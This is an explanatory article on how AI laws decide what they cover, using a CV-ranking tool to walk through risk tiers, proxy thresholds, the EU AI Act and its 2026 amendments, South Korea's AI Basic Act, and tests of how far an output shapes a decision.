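# How AI laws decide what they cover: risk tiers, thresholds and liability triggers

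## What a legal category does

AI law consists of the statutes, regulations and government orders that place duties on people and companies that make, sell or use artificial intelligence. Artificial intelligence includes spam filters, translation tools, programs that screen job applicants and chatbots that write software. A duty that makes sense for one of these can be pointless for another, so every AI law needs a test for what it applies to. Legislators have based these tests on a system's intended use, the computation used to train it, its capabilities, the size of the company behind it, its purchase by a government, and the harm it has caused. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by the state's governor, describes the drafter's problem as determining "which entities must comply with which obligations".

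### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. An employer uploads a job description and 400 CVs, and the software returns the 400 names in order, each with a score. The company pays another firm for access to a general-purpose model, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build products on. The company did not train the model, but it adds written instructions, a scoring scheme and a web page.

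The *model* here is the trained mathematical core that takes in text and returns text. The *system* is the whole product an employer logs in to, including the model. Thousands of systems can use the same model, and a software company can replace the model in its product overnight without customers noticing.

The law also classifies companies by role. A *provider* makes a model or system and offers it under its own name (most US statutes call this party the developer). A *deployer* uses a system in its own activities. In the hiring case, the AI firm is the model's provider, the software company is the system's provider, and the employer is the deployer. An employer that wrote its own ranking tool and used it in-house would be both provider and deployer.

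These distinctions matter because an unfair ranking can start with any of the three companies. The AI firm's model may score otherwise identical CVs differently depending on the name. The software company may have instructed the model to mark down gaps in employment, which hurts parents and people who have been ill. Or the employer may interview the top ten candidates and never open the other 390 files. A law that covers only the AI firm does not address the software company's instructions or the employer's failure to read the remaining files.

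### Trigger, duty and decider

A *legal trigger* is the condition that must hold before a legal duty or liability applies. Suppose a law requires anyone who sells a system for ranking job applicants to test it for bias before the sale. Selling a system for that use is the trigger, and testing it is the duty. A drafter can change either one without changing the other, for example by widening the trigger to cover every system that employers use on their staff, or by making the duty stricter and requiring a yearly outside audit.

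It also matters a great deal who decides whether the condition holds. This could be a regulator, a court, an independent auditor or the company itself. Leaving the decision to the company takes little effort, since it knows its own product, but the company also has the most to gain from answering no. Drawing on New York's experience, Bommasani and colleagues warn that a policy may fail through "widespread null compliance" when companies alone determine whether they are in scope. Hardly anyone files anything, and an outsider cannot tell an exempt company from one in breach. The problem is not limited to New York. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, cite the legal scholar Ebers for the finding that providers largely certify their own compliance under the EU AI Act, the European Union's general AI statute.

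### The label and the definition

Whoever decides whether a law applies works from the definition of the words in its trigger, which can differ considerably from what the words suggest. For example, on 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directed US federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in correspondence, websites, reports and other documents that are not statutes.

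The order defines Super Intelligence as anything that already counts as artificial intelligence under section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, according to the definition quoted in Giella (2026), *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. That section covers machine-based systems that can make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives people have set. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), concluded that the order changes federal terminology, but that the reach of federal law stays the same unless Congress amends the statutes. Existing regulations and contracts also keep their old wording.

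A federal document about "SI systems" covers the hiring tool, at least if the document uses the order's definition, because the tool makes recommendations for an objective that the employer has set. A software company that relied on the label alone would conclude that the document had nothing to do with its product, since the AI industry usually uses "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical intellect that goes beyond human abilities, and the tool only sorts CVs.

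Having two names for one category creates work. In *AI by any other name?* (2026), Dickey expects organisations to see "SI" in federal papers while state laws, contracts and vendor questionnaires continue to use "AI", and cautions that the two terms may not match in every legal setting. California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to keep using "AI". Giella found federal agencies using both terms, sometimes on the same web page.

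Changing the definition, by contrast, could change which systems the law covers. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a federal definition of Super Intelligence for Congress to enact, along with possible changes to the existing definition of AI. If Congress replaced the present wording with one that covered only systems beyond human ability, every statute that relied on that wording would stop covering the hiring tool, even though the tool itself had not changed. That looks unlikely for now. Representative Ted Lieu of California has said that Congress will not adopt the term, except for models at or close to actual superintelligence.

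### Proxies and their two errors

Drafters base a law's trigger on a *proxy*, a measurable feature that stands in for the risk. Nobody could apply a trigger that covered every unfair hiring system and no others, because finding out which systems are unfair is most of the work the law is supposed to bring about. A legislator worried about unfair hiring could instead cover systems sold for ranking job applicants, using that purpose as a proxy for likely unfair treatment. Several laws use training computation above a fixed amount as a proxy for dangerous ability.

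A trigger that relies on a proxy can be *over-inclusive*, covering systems that do not pose the risk, or *under-inclusive*, leaving out systems that do. Most triggers are both. Bommasani and colleagues say this is partly because most risks vary continuously, while a threshold sorts cases into two groups. They give the example of US banking law, which treats banks with $250 billion or more in assets as systemically important. A bank with $249 billion is hardly safer than one with $250 billion.

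Moving a line mostly trades one error for the other. A better proxy can reduce both, but how closely it tracks the harm depends on what people know how to measure. US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, which a laboratory can check, and lead content is very nearly the danger itself. Fairness in hiring has no agreed laboratory test, so a drafter has to use a proxy further from the harm, such as a system's stated use. Bommasani and colleagues add that it matters whether an outsider can verify the measurement. A regulator with access to a model can rerun a test of its behaviour, but the amount of training data may be impossible to determine from outside.

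Some invented numbers illustrate the errors. Suppose there are 1,000 AI systems on a market, 100 of them harmful, and a trigger catches 150 systems, of which 80 are harmful. The trigger misses 20 harmful systems and puts duties on 70 harmless ones. Then the providers of 30 of the 80 harmful systems redesign them to no longer meet the condition, without making them any safer. The trigger now catches 120 systems, of which 50 are harmful, and misses 50 harmful ones. The last column of the table shows the result if the providers instead remove the danger from those 30 systems, which then leave the category for that reason.

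| | At the start | 30 escape, still harmful | 30 leave after becoming safe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful systems on the market | 100 | 100 | 70 |
| Systems the trigger catches | 150 | 120 | 120 |
| Harmful systems caught | 80 | 50 | 50 |
| Harmless systems caught | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Harmful systems missed | 20 | 50 | 20 |

In both versions, a regulator who keeps a register of covered systems sees it shrink from 150 entries to 120, of which 50 are harmful. The versions differ only in the systems that are not on the register, which the regulator is not looking at. In the bad version, the share of those systems that are harmful rises from 2.4 percent (20 of 850) to 5.7 percent (50 of 880).

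Evasion also lowers the law's benefit relative to its cost. Suppose the law requires an audit costing *c* for each system that meets the trigger, and auditing a harmful system prevents harm worth *b*. Before the evasion, the audits are worth their cost if 80*b* exceeds 150*c*, so *b* must be more than 1.875 times *c*. Afterward, 50*b* must exceed 120*c*, so *b* must be more than 2.4 times *c*. Providers of harmless systems still pay the same amount, but the audits prevent less harm.

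The arithmetic assumes more knowledge than real regulators have, because it takes as given which 100 systems are harmful. It also treats every harmful system as equally bad. If half the country's employers used one of the 20 systems that the trigger missed at the start, that system could do more harm than the 80 it caught.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers call a speed limit of "no faster than 55 miles an hour" a *rule* and one of "no faster than is reasonable" a *standard*. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the economist and legal scholar Louis Kaplow distinguished the two by when someone works out what the law requires. Lawmakers do this for a rule before people act, while a judge or official does it for a standard afterwards, for the case at hand.

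Kaplow argues that the choice between a rule and a standard depends on how often the same situation comes up. A rule takes more work to write, because somebody has to study the problem in advance. A standard takes more work to apply, because everyone who wants to obey it has to predict what a court will think, and the court then has to work out the answer. If the same situation comes up thousands of times, it takes less work to study it once and write a rule. If situations are rare and unlike one another, much of the advance study is wasted and a standard works better.

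By this reasoning, hiring tools suit a rule, since many employers buy similar products for the same purpose. The most advanced general-purpose models seem to suit a standard, since only a handful of companies make them and each new model differs from the last. Yet legislators have mostly identified those models with a rule, a threshold for the amount of training computation. This makes sense if what triggers the law is considered separately from the duties it imposes. A company deciding whether to hire a compliance team wants to know definitely whether the law applies to it, and a numerical threshold makes that easy to determine. It is much harder to specify in advance what the company must do about a model unlike any before it, and drafters often leave that part as a standard.

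The standard is often some version of "acceptable risk". Levy and Perl looked at the EU AI Act, the voluntary risk framework of the US standards agency NIST and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and found that none of them quantifies it. In aviation engineering, a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail with a probability of no more than one in a billion per hour of operation. Levy and Perl want a similar limit for AI, applied in two stages. A public authority would first set the highest acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions, ε, in which the system has to work. A statistical test would then compute an upper bound on the system's actual failure rate, and the system would pass if that bound was below δ. This would separate the authority's value judgment from the tester's measurement, two things that present practice tends to blur.

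The demonstration uses an automatic braking system, and the scheme probably suits braking better than hiring. Everyone would agree that a car has failed if it does not brake for a pedestrian, but whether a ranking has failed by placing an applicant ninth depends on where one thinks she should have been placed, which test data cannot settle. The test also measures errors under random disturbance and excludes deliberate attack, so the certificate does not cover an applicant who hides flattering text in a CV to fool the software. Still, asking an authority to state δ publicly would at least show where it had no answer.

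### Before harm and after it

A law can impose duties before anything goes wrong, such as testing, documentation or registration, or it can make someone pay for harm afterwards, which is called *liability*. Liability requires actual harm, and usually also a defect or fault and a causal link to the injury. This avoids much of the guesswork about which systems will turn out harmful, because a provider whose tool never hurts anyone pays no damages, even if the tool looked dangerous at release.

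Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) argues that whether the threat of paying damages is enough to make companies careful depends on four factors. Liability works well when companies know more about their risks than regulators do, and it saves administrative costs because the legal process starts only when harm occurs. It works badly when a company could not afford the damages or when victims are unlikely to sue. Both problems are easy to find in AI. A rejected applicant may never learn that software ranked her 212th out of 400, and even if she did, she would have little to gain from a lawsuit. A large enough disaster would bankrupt the firm that trains the general-purpose model long before it had compensated everyone.

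Incident reporting sits in between, because an event triggers the duty, but the duty is to tell the authorities rather than to pay compensation. Bommasani and colleagues favour it for AI partly because regulators need not list every source of danger in advance and can learn about new ones from the reports. Regulators must still define an incident, and the definition can again be too broad, burying serious cases among minor ones, or too narrow, missing those nobody foresaw. Bommasani and colleagues advise starting with narrow criteria and widening them as reports come in. They also concede that even mandatory reporting can go largely ignored, and cite evidence of low compliance in the reporting of adverse reactions to vaccines.

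The timing of a legal duty limits which proxies the law can use, because facts about an AI system become available at different times. Bommasani and colleagues point out that a developer can estimate training computation before training begins, but can get test results only once the model is finished and user numbers only after its release. A duty to choose training data carefully therefore cannot depend on how many customers the product later has. The hiring tool's stated use is informative and available very early, because the software company has to tell employers what the product is for in order to sell it. The EU AI Act sorts systems into its risk tiers largely by that stated use.

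## Risk tiers based on what a system is for

The EU AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Its duties come in *risk tiers*, classes of AI systems or uses that each carry a fixed set of obligations. The European Commission's public overview, *AI Act*, shows a pyramid of four tiers: unacceptable risk, high risk, limited risk, and minimal or no risk. A system can fall into more than one tier, although the pyramid suggests otherwise. For example, a high-risk system that chats with job applicants also has to tell them that they are talking to a machine. The classification is easier to follow as a series of questions. The wording below has been in force since July 2026, when the EU amended the Act. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) has the full text.

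### From definition to tier

Article 3 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The hiring tool qualifies because its model works out a ranking that nobody wrote down in advance. A script that deletes every CV without the word "Python" probably does not qualify, even if it rejects more good applicants than the tool does, because a person fixed its rule beforehand. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and systems built solely for scientific research. It does cover providers outside the EU, such as one in Texas, if people in the EU use their system's output.

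If something counts as an AI system, the next step is to check it against Article 5, which bans certain practices outright. These include social scoring, scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases, and exploiting people's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Most of the bans apply only under narrow conditions. For instance, predicting that someone will commit a crime is banned only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality traits. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

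The same technology can fall into different tiers depending on where it is used. Suppose the software company adds a video interview feature that infers from applicants' faces how nervous they are. Article 5 would very likely prohibit the feature, because it bans systems that infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. A shop that used the same software on its customers would have a high-risk system, which is legal if it meets the requirements.

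A system that Article 5 does not ban can still be high-risk by either of two routes. The first, in Article 6(1), covers physical products. The AI system must be a product covered by one of the EU safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must need a *third-party conformity assessment*, meaning a check by an outside body before it goes on sale. Section A of Annex I lists the laws on toys, lifts, medical devices and several other kinds of goods. Section B lists those on cars, aircraft, trains and ships. Most of the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly to products under Section B, so the EU has to write them into each sector's own rules.

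Article 6(2) is the route for uses. It makes a system high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which has eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. There are 25 entries under these headings. The hiring tool falls squarely under the employment entry for systems meant "to analyse and filter job applications, and to evaluate candidates". Some of the other entries stop at surprisingly fine lines:

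- Credit scoring is on the list, but detecting financial fraud is not.
- Pricing life and health insurance is on it, but pricing car insurance is not.
- Picking a face out of a crowd is on it, but confirming that a traveller matches her own passport is not.

A system on the list can still be exempt under Article 6(3) if it does not materially influence decisions.

The remaining duties, on transparency, are in Article 50 and apply whether or not a system is high-risk. Providers of chatbots must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine, and providers of systems that generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable way. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. The Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July, less than two weeks before the duties began to apply (Piñeiro, 2026, *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones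 de transparencia para los proveedores*).

A spam filter or a film recommender usually meets none of these conditions. Its provider still has one small obligation under Article 4, which requires everyone who provides or deploys an AI system to support their staff's understanding of AI.

| Tier | What puts a system there | Main duties | Applies from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | A practice in Article 5 | Do not sell it or use it | 2 February 2025 (2 December 2026 for the newest bans) |
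| High-risk use | A use in Annex III | Requirements on risk, data, records, oversight and accuracy | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk product | A product or safety component under Annex I | The same requirements, fitted into existing product checks | 2 August 2028 |
| Transparency | Chatbots, synthetic media, emotion recognition | Tell people, or mark the output | 2 August 2026 |
| Everything else | None of the above | Support staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 |

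The Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter that relies little on intended purpose. The chapter sets extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk".

### What high-risk status costs

The high-risk tier carries far more requirements than the tiers below it. The software company behind the hiring tool would have to run a risk management process throughout the product's life. Its training and test data would have to be relevant and sufficiently representative of the people the tool ranks. The company would have to write technical documentation and keep it for ten years, build in automatic logging, state the tool's accuracy in the instructions, and design the product so that a person can understand a ranking and overrule it. It would also need a quality management system, an entry in an EU database and a CE mark, the label manufacturers use to declare that their goods meet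 EU rules.

The employer has duties too. It must follow the instructions, assign oversight to someone with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the logs for at least six months. It must inform workers and their representatives before it uses such a system on them, and tell applicants that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them.

The provider checks its own work for nearly every system listed in Annex III. Under this procedure, which the Act calls internal control, the provider verifies its quality system, examines its own documentation and signs a declaration. Only biometric systems on the list may need an outside body. The Act also requires that the risk left over after all precautions "is judged to be acceptable", without specifying who judges it. Under internal control, the provider does. If someone notices that a company got it wrong, the company faces fines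 of up to €15 million or 3 percent of global annual turnover, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026).

### Why the stated purpose decides

Most of the classification depends on a system's *intended purpose*, which Article 3(12) defines as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, promotional and sales materials, statements and technical documentation are the evidence of that purpose.

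The drafters had good reasons for using purpose as a proxy for risk. The same general-purpose model can be used in a recipe finder and a hiring tool, and a regulator could not tell by inspecting the model which of the two might keep someone from getting a job. A system's purpose is also known early, and the legal duties depend on it. Test thresholds must be "appropriate to the intended purpose", and data must represent the people on whom the provider means the system to be used, who cannot be identified if the system has no particular use.

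The Act separates a system's intended purpose from *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which is use outside that purpose that a provider could have predicted from ordinary human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems have to plan for such misuse, but it does not normally put a system in the high-risk tier.

That gives the provider considerable control over its system's tier, since it writes both the instructions and the advertisements. A company that wants to avoid the cost of high-risk status can write "not for recruitment" in its terms of service, though that disclaimer may not be enough.

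### The assistant that is not for hiring

The best available guidance is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. Suppose a company sells a general office assistant that drafts emails, summarises documents and answers questions about uploaded files. Its terms of service forbid use in recruitment, but its website has a testimonial from a personnel manager who used it to cut a week of shortlisting to an hour, and the product comes with a ready-made prompt called "Compare candidates".

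This assistant is high-risk under the draft. The statutory definition already counts promotional materials as evidence of purpose, so the testimonial and the prompt matter as much as the terms. The European Commission adds that "merely asserting" an exclusion is not enough if the provider's overall presentation, examples or product positioning effectively promote the excluded use. Limitations must be clear, concrete and consistent across all materials.

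The case gets harder if the company deletes the testimonial and the prompt but keeps the slogan "for every task in your business", because nothing then promotes hiring in particular. The company would have a better argument but would probably still lose, because the slogan contradicts the terms and, under the draft, limits should be coherent everywhere.

Under the draft, a company's system can still be high-risk if the company never mentions hiring and excludes no uses. If the materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will deem its purpose to include them, in particular where such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Ranking CVs is both for any competent assistant in 2026. Read literally, this makes every general assistant high-risk unless its provider rules out the uses in Annex III and markets the product accordingly.

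A court might not go as far as the draft guidelines. The Act defines a system's purpose as the use the provider intends, and it has a separate term for uses the provider ought to foresee. The draft comes close to merging the two, so a provider could argue that the Commission has rewritten Article 3(12). The European Commission acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But a purely literal reading would let companies sell assistants for any use without intending a particular one, and legislators are unlikely to have wanted that.

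A careful provider therefore genuinely excludes hiring as a use in all its materials. If an employer has the assistant rank applicants anyway, the duties may move to the employer. Under Article 25, anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk counts as its provider. The original provider normally has to help with documentation and technical access, but not if it clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A small firm could therefore end up with the full set of provider duties for a product whose inner workings it cannot inspect. It is unclear whether typing "rank these CVs" into a chat window is enough to change a system's purpose. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

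The European Commission has not yet published the final classification guidelines, and its page for them offers only the draft. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026, but even the draft was more than three months late. The consultation was extended by one month and closed on 23 July, according to the law firm Arendt. Secure Privacy, a company that sells compliance software, reports that the Commission has promised to adopt the final text by the end of 2026.

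### What the 2026 amendments changed

The high-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, such as hiring, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), signed on 8 July and in force from 27 July, delayed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for products under Annex I from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

The stated reason was that too few of the technical standards and enforcement authorities were ready. A company can show compliance most easily by following *harmonised standards*, which are technical specifications that the EU's standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A system that meets them is presumed to comply with the law. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published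 one standard, on quality management, in October 2026, and the rest are still in development. Many member states had also been slow to appoint the authorities to enforce the Act.

The delay may leave some systems exempt long after the rules begin to apply. Under Article 111(2), a high-risk system already on the market at that point stays exempt until its design changes significantly. The European Parliament and Council explain in the Omnibus that if the provider has lawfully sold even one copy before the date, later copies of the same type and model are exempt too. A hiring tool first sold in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the high-risk rules for years. Systems meant for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030. This kind of clause suits lifts, whose design stays the same for a decade, much better than software that changes every few weeks. Someone will eventually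 have to decide which software updates count as significant changes.

#### New bans that do not rely on purpose

The Omnibus also added two prohibitions, which the Commission counts as one. They took effect on 2 December 2026 and cover AI systems that generate realistic intimate images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The immediate targets are "nudification" apps, which alter ordinary photographs to make people appear undressed.

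Legislators gave the ban two alternative conditions because a provider could easily have dodged one based on intended purpose alone by advertising only its image generator's innocent uses. A provider breaks the ban if generating such material is the system's intended purpose. It also does so if such material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. These safeguards can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse, and blocking or detecting misuse while the system runs.

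Whether a user breaks the ban still depends on the user's purpose. A designer who makes furniture pictures with a badly protected generator does not break it, and neither does someone who produces a forbidden image by accident. Someone who deliberately gets around the safeguards of a well-protected generator does.

This is the clearest case in the Act of legislators declining to rely on a provider's own account of what its product is for. That makes the law less certain. A company can tell its product's intended purpose from its own marketing material, but whether its safeguards are adequate depends on the state of the art and on how inventive its users turn out to be.

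#### A narrower "safety component"

The third change narrows the definition of a safety component in a product. The old definition covered any component that fulfilled a safety function or whose failure would endanger health, safety or property. According to the European Parliament and Council, this was too unclear for providers to apply and could cover systems that posed little danger. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property. A new paragraph excludes systems used solely for non-safety aspects of user assistance, performance optimisation, efficiency, automation, convenience or quality control.

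In a building with four lifts, software that monitors the doorway and stops the doors from closing on a passenger is a safety component. Software that decides which car to send to the ninth floor optimises performance, so it seems to fall under the exclusion. Under the paragraph after the exclusion, however, any system whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component. The dispatching software is therefore excluded if a bug could only keep people waiting, but it is a safety component if a bug could move a car while someone is stepping into it, whatever the manufacturer calls it.

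The change is smaller than it first looks. It mostly helps makers of convenience features in regulated products, who can now point to explicit wording. Another paragraph helps makers of devices that need an outside assessment only for a reason such as radio interference, which no longer counts towards high-risk status.

The Omnibus moved the machinery law from Section A of Annex I to Section B, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to industrial machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules, which must apply by 2 August 2028. For products that stay in Section A, the Commission can lift individual AI Act duties where the product's own safety law already gives equal protection.

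### How many systems are high-risk?

When the Commission proposed the Act in 2021, it estimated that 5 to 15 percent of AI systems would be high-risk. appliedAI, a German initiative that helps companies adopt AI, tested the estimate in *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023). It collected 106 AI systems from business functions such as personnel, customer service, accounting and legal work, and tried to place each in a risk tier under the draft law.

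They classified 18 percent of the systems as high-risk and 42 percent as low-risk, but could not tell which category the other 40 percent belonged in. The true high-risk share in the sample could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 percent, and even the low end is above the Commission's range. The unclear cases were mainly in critical infrastructure, employment, law enforcement and product safety. One system was possibly prohibited.

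Another early estimate was closer to the low end. For *Quantitative Study about the Estimated Impact of the AI Act* (2023), Hauer, Krafft and colleagues had computer scientists and lawyers sort a list of AI products and projects using the Commission's first draft. They found that the Act would regulate about 30 percent of them in some way. They too complained that it was often unclear whether a provision applied.

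Neither sample was drawn at random from the market, and neither group could take account of the final wording or the 2026 amendments, so the percentages are out of date. The 40 percent of cases found unclear is the more interesting figure, because the people classifying them knew the draft law well and had time to think about each one. An ordinary company would presumably have found more of the cases unclear, or would have settled them in its own favour.

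### Does a list measure risk?

Article 3 of the Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, but placing a system in a tier doesn't require calculating it. A hiring tool that ranks 12 applicants a year for a bakery and one that ranks two million for a supermarket chain are both high-risk because Annex III lists hiring as a high-risk use.

The legal scholar Martin Ebers makes this complaint in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He supports risk-based regulation but argues that important parts of the Act are not risk-based. He objects that the categories are closed and fixed in advance, that the evidence behind them is thin, and that the Act weighs risks without properly weighing benefits. He thinks a system's tier should depend more on the actual case. By contrast, Sandra Wachter's *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability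 Directives* (2024) criticizes the list for what it leaves out, including most of finance, most types of insurance, and consumer products such as chatbots and pricing algorithms.

The two criticisms correspond to over-inclusion and under-inclusion, the two errors of any proxy. The bakery's hiring tool is an example of over-inclusion. A text-only companion chatbot that a lonely person talks to for five hours a day is an example of under-inclusion, because no entry in Annex III describes it. Its provider's main duty is to make clear that it is a machine, which the user already knows, unless the chatbot manipulates or exploits its users badly enough to fall under Article 5.

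The usual defence of the list is legal certainty. A company needs to know its tier before it builds the product, and a case-by-case assessment of probability and severity would leave it unsure until a regulator or court had reviewed the product. The provider would also make that assessment itself, at least at first, and a vaguer test would give it more room to choose a favourable tier. Kaplow's argument for rules in recurring situations also supports using a list.

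In a sense the Act does measure risk, one category at a time. Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III or remove them without a new law. It must consider 11 criteria, including how widely a kind of system is used, the harm it has already caused, whether people can opt out, and how easily someone can reverse the outcome. The criteria also include the likely benefits, which partly answers Ebers. The Commission must review Annex III every year.

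The Commission can add a new use only if it poses at least as much risk as those already on the list and belongs to one of the eight existing areas. Among Wachter's examples, car insurance could perhaps fit under essential private services. The companion chatbot fits none of the areas, so adding it would take an amendment by Parliament and the Council, however much harm it was shown to cause. The Commission's first report on whether to add new areas is not due until August 2028.

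The argument that a list provides certainty is sound where the list is clear. Nobody who sells software for ranking applicants can seriously doubt its tier. But a list that does not measure individual risk should provide certainty in return, and if specialists cannot place 40 percent of ordinary business systems, it provides less than its defenders claim. The guidelines should reduce that share overall, but they may increase it for general assistants, whose tier will depend on how consistently several departments of one company describe the same product.

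### South Korea's "high-impact" systems

Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, a system is *high-impact* if it operates in an area on a statutory list and may also significantly affect, or endanger, people's lives, physical safety or basic rights. The list resembles Annex III and includes energy, drinking water, health care, transport, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, school assessment, and decisions such as hiring and lending. The government can add areas by decree, which gives it more freedom than the Commission has.

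The hiring tool is also in a listed area in Korea. Before offering it, the provider must determine whether its effect on applicants is significant. A provider that is unsure can ask the science ministry for a ruling. High-impact status brings duties to manage risks, explain results, protect users, keep records and provide human oversight. The Korean act has no tier of prohibited practices, and its maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000.

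A Korean provider of a listed system must therefore comply unless it can show that the system is not significant enough to be covered. Under the EU Act, a provider can make the same argument only through an exception to the list, and that exception depends on how much the system's output influences the final decision.

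## How far an output must shape a decision

Whether an AI law applies can depend on an *influence test*, a trigger based on how far an AI output shapes a decision about a person. For example, a hiring tool may rank 400 candidates, but a recruiter chooses whom to interview. Unlike the tool's stated purpose, its influence depends on how the recruiter uses the ranking, so a law can cover the same tool at one employer but not at another.

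The table sets out five of these tests, starting with the one that covers least.

| Test | An output counts if | What a human reviewer changes | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California privacy rules | The business uses it to decide without human involvement | An informed reviewer with authority takes the tool outside the rules | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
| GDPR Article 22 | The decision rests solely on it, or another company "draws strongly" on it | A reviewer helps only by not leaning heavily on the output | In force since 2018 |
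| New York City Local Law 144 | It is the only factor, the heaviest factor, or overrules other conclusions | The tool is outside if something else weighs at least as much | Enforced since July 2023 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | It is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome | The employer can rebut a presumption of influence with evidence | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | It assists the decision and could alter it | Very little | Replaced before it took effect |

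This order reflects a court ruling and statutory definitions as well as the wording of the laws. Because of the ruling, "solely" in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is not narrower than California's "replace or substantially replace", although it sounds narrower. Colorado's 2024 law defines "substantial factor" in a way that sets a lower bar than the "non-de minimis factor" in its successor, despite the stronger wording.

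### When a person takes the tool outside the law

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a statute allows it, or the person explicitly consents. One example of such a decision in the regulation's preamble is online recruiting without human intervention.

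Under guidelines from the European data protection authorities, an employer cannot avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by having someone click "approve" 400 times. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

Article 22 is harder to apply when one company computes a score and another makes the decision. After a bank refused her a loan, a woman in Germany asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that the decision was the bank's. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person (case C-634/21). If SCHUFA's argument had succeeded, she could not have got an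 explanation from either company, because the bank did not know how the score worked and SCHUFA would have had no duty to tell her.

The court did not specify how much reliance counts as "strongly". The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time. An employer that rejects everyone ranked below 20th place is acting much like a bank that follows the score, and the software company would then be making automated decisions itself. The argument is much weaker if recruiters regularly invite people from the bottom half of the list.

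California's privacy rules are easier to avoid. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), a tool "substantially replaces" human decision-making only if the business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Earlier drafts also covered outputs that were a key factor in a person's decision, but California's privacy agency dropped that wording before it finished the rules in 2025.

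Suppose the recruiter opens the 20 highest-ranked CVs, reads them properly and invites ten people. She meets all three conditions for those 20 applicants. For the other 380 she looked only at the ranking, so the employer seems to have rejected them without human involvement, and the rules would apply to those rejections. The employer could avoid this by having her read all 400 CVs, but that would take 20 hours at three minutes each, and the employer bought the tool to save that time.

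A business covered by the rules must tell people before it uses the tool and offer them either an opt-out or an appeal to a human. Zweifel-Keegan notes that a hiring tool can be exempt from the opt-out and appeal requirement if it assesses only a person's ability to do the job, works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate.

### How often reviewers follow the machine

Under California's test, a reviewer with knowledge and authority counts as deciding for herself. Experiments have produced mixed evidence on how far this is true.

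In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues had 528 people choose candidates for 16 occupations with advice from a simulated AI. Without advice, or with advice that favoured no race, participants picked candidates of different races at equal rates. When the advice favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time. The CVs were matched for quality, so differences in merit do not explain these choices. Some participants followed the advice even though they thought it was poor or unimportant. However, the participants were volunteers choosing among invented candidates.

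AI can sway professional recruiters too. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 of them to assess 44 CVs each and randomly varied the quality of the AI that assisted them. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on the CVs and were more likely to accept its pick automatically. They were less accurate than those with the worse AI. If that holds generally, reviewers whose attention a law relies on will become less attentive as the tools improve.

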